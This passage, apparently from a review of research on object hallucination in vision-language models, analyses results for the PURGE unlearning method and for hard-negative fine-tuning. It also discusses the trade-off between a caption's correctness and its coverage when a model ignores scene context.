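| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.2% → 20.7% | 1.7 → 1.5 | 55.8% → 68.2% |

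Here, coverage of true objects rose for all three models even as false objects decreased. The paper does not report caption length. Longer captions could explain some of the higher coverage, but they would normally raise CHAIRₛ, which fell.

Whether PURGE removed the association is a separate question. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.6-7B on all four combinations of object and associated cue. The table shows the model's accuracies converted into shares of "yes" answers, with boats and water standing for all the pairs.

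| Photograph | Original model | After PURGE |
|---|---|---|
| Boat and water | 60% | 83% |
| Boat without water | 52% | 77% |
| Water without a boat | 68% | 41% |
| Neither | 55% | 30% |

Calculated from these figures, the object effect (the change in the share of "yes" answers when a boat is present) rose from −5.5 points to 44.5 after PURGE, while the scene effect (the change when water is present) fell from 10.5 points to 8.5. For the two Qwen models, the scene effect went from 8.5 points to 9.5 and from 5 to 3.5. On this test, PURGE made the answers depend much more on the object but left the influence of the surroundings almost unchanged. The model also did not adopt the new shortcut, since it accepted more boats on water than before.

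Another test supports the unlearning explanation better. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with replaced objects, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the remaining object fell by 4.5 points after the edit, compared with 1.7 points when PURGE was used. Part of the smaller drop may reflect fewer errors of every kind, because accuracy on the unedited photographs also rose, from 80.2% to 91.3%.

Some of the baseline results are hard to believe. In the table above, the original model accepts an absent boat more often than a real one. Its POPE results imply that it accepted about 20% of absent objects in the random version but none in the adversarial version, the reverse of the usual pattern. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.6 with PURGE on MM-SpuBench is reported as 71.9% in one place and 78.3% in another. The main results come from single training runs. Repeated runs with half the training data gave similar scores,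 but that would not reveal a mistake in the evaluation. The large improvements therefore need independent confirmation.

### Fine-tuning on nearly correct answers

A hard negative is a wrong answer that differs from the right one in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". Training with hard negatives should improve a model's compositional reasoning, which is its ability to combine objects, positions and other details correctly. If failures of compositional reasoning cause hallucinations, this training should also reduce hallucinations.

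In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) first looked for a link between compositional errors and errors about which objects are present. For each of 200 images, the study compared three models' accuracy on compositional questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rate on up to six questions about whether an object was present. The correlation was −0.05 for all three models, with a 95% interval of about −0.19 to 0.09.

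This is weak evidence against a link. The test set had 423 compositional questions for 200 images, or about two per image, so one lucky answer could greatly change an image's score. Some objects missing from the labels may have been in the photographs. All three comparisons used LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rates, so only one compared a model with itself. The interval rules out a moderate correlation between these scores, but noisy measurements make a real correlation look smaller, so a link between the underlying abilities could be stronger. The study did not test captions.

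The fine-tuning had mixed effects. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on an independent set of questions about spatial relations from 62.8% to 85.9%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B gained only 3.2 points. To test whether the models were using the images better, Chodavarapu repeated the original benchmark with a plain grey image. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-NeXT scored 9.5 points higher on spatial questions with the real image than with the grey one, and after fine-tuning it scored about 15.5 points higher. For LLaVA-1.5, the gain from the real image fell from 8.8 points to −0.7, so that model had learned to answer from the text.

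LLaVA-1.5 also became more likely to accept absent objects as present. The share it accepted rose from about 11% to 35% on POPE's adversarial questions and from 1% to 10% on questions about random objects. The training questions were only about objects that were present, so the model may have learned to assume that anything mentioned in a question is there. Training on the correct answers alone had much the same effect, so the hard negatives were not the main cause.

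### The cost of ignoring context

A remedy that made a model ignore surroundings completely would also remove useful evidence about objects that are hard to see. Suppose a spoon is half hidden behind a bowl, and what is visible is five times more likely with a spoon there than without one. On a laid table, the prior odds of a spoon might be 1 to 2, so the model should consider it 71% probable. If the model ignored the table and used the odds for photographs in general, say 1 to 30, the probability would be only 14%. (The figures are invented.)

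PURGE's results show some signs of this drawback. After unlearning, LLaVA-1.6 made new errors in 18 of 2,400 answers on MM-SpuBench, 12 of 4,000 on POPE and 14 of 4,000 on AMBER. These errors mostly involved small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects. PURGE corrected far more answers than it spoiled, but the paper does not report how many such objects the tests contained, so we can't calculate how often the model missed them.

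Coverage averaged over all objects can also obscure the problem, because it would still rise if a model mentioned fewer partly hidden objects but enough additional large ones. Researchers could detect this loss by reporting coverage separately for small and partly hidden objects, in both usual and unusual surroundings. If a remedy lowered coverage mainly for partly hidden objects in their usual surroundings, it would be discarding useful context.

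How much coverage is worth giving up for correctness depends on the reader. Biten and colleagues cite the study of blind Twitter users as evidence that visually impaired people prefer correct captions to complete ones. A blind person choosing a holiday photograph to share may not mind a caption that leaves out a distant bird. But someone looking for a spoon on a crowded table would get more help from "there may be a spoon behind the bowl" than from a caption that doesn't mention the spoon.
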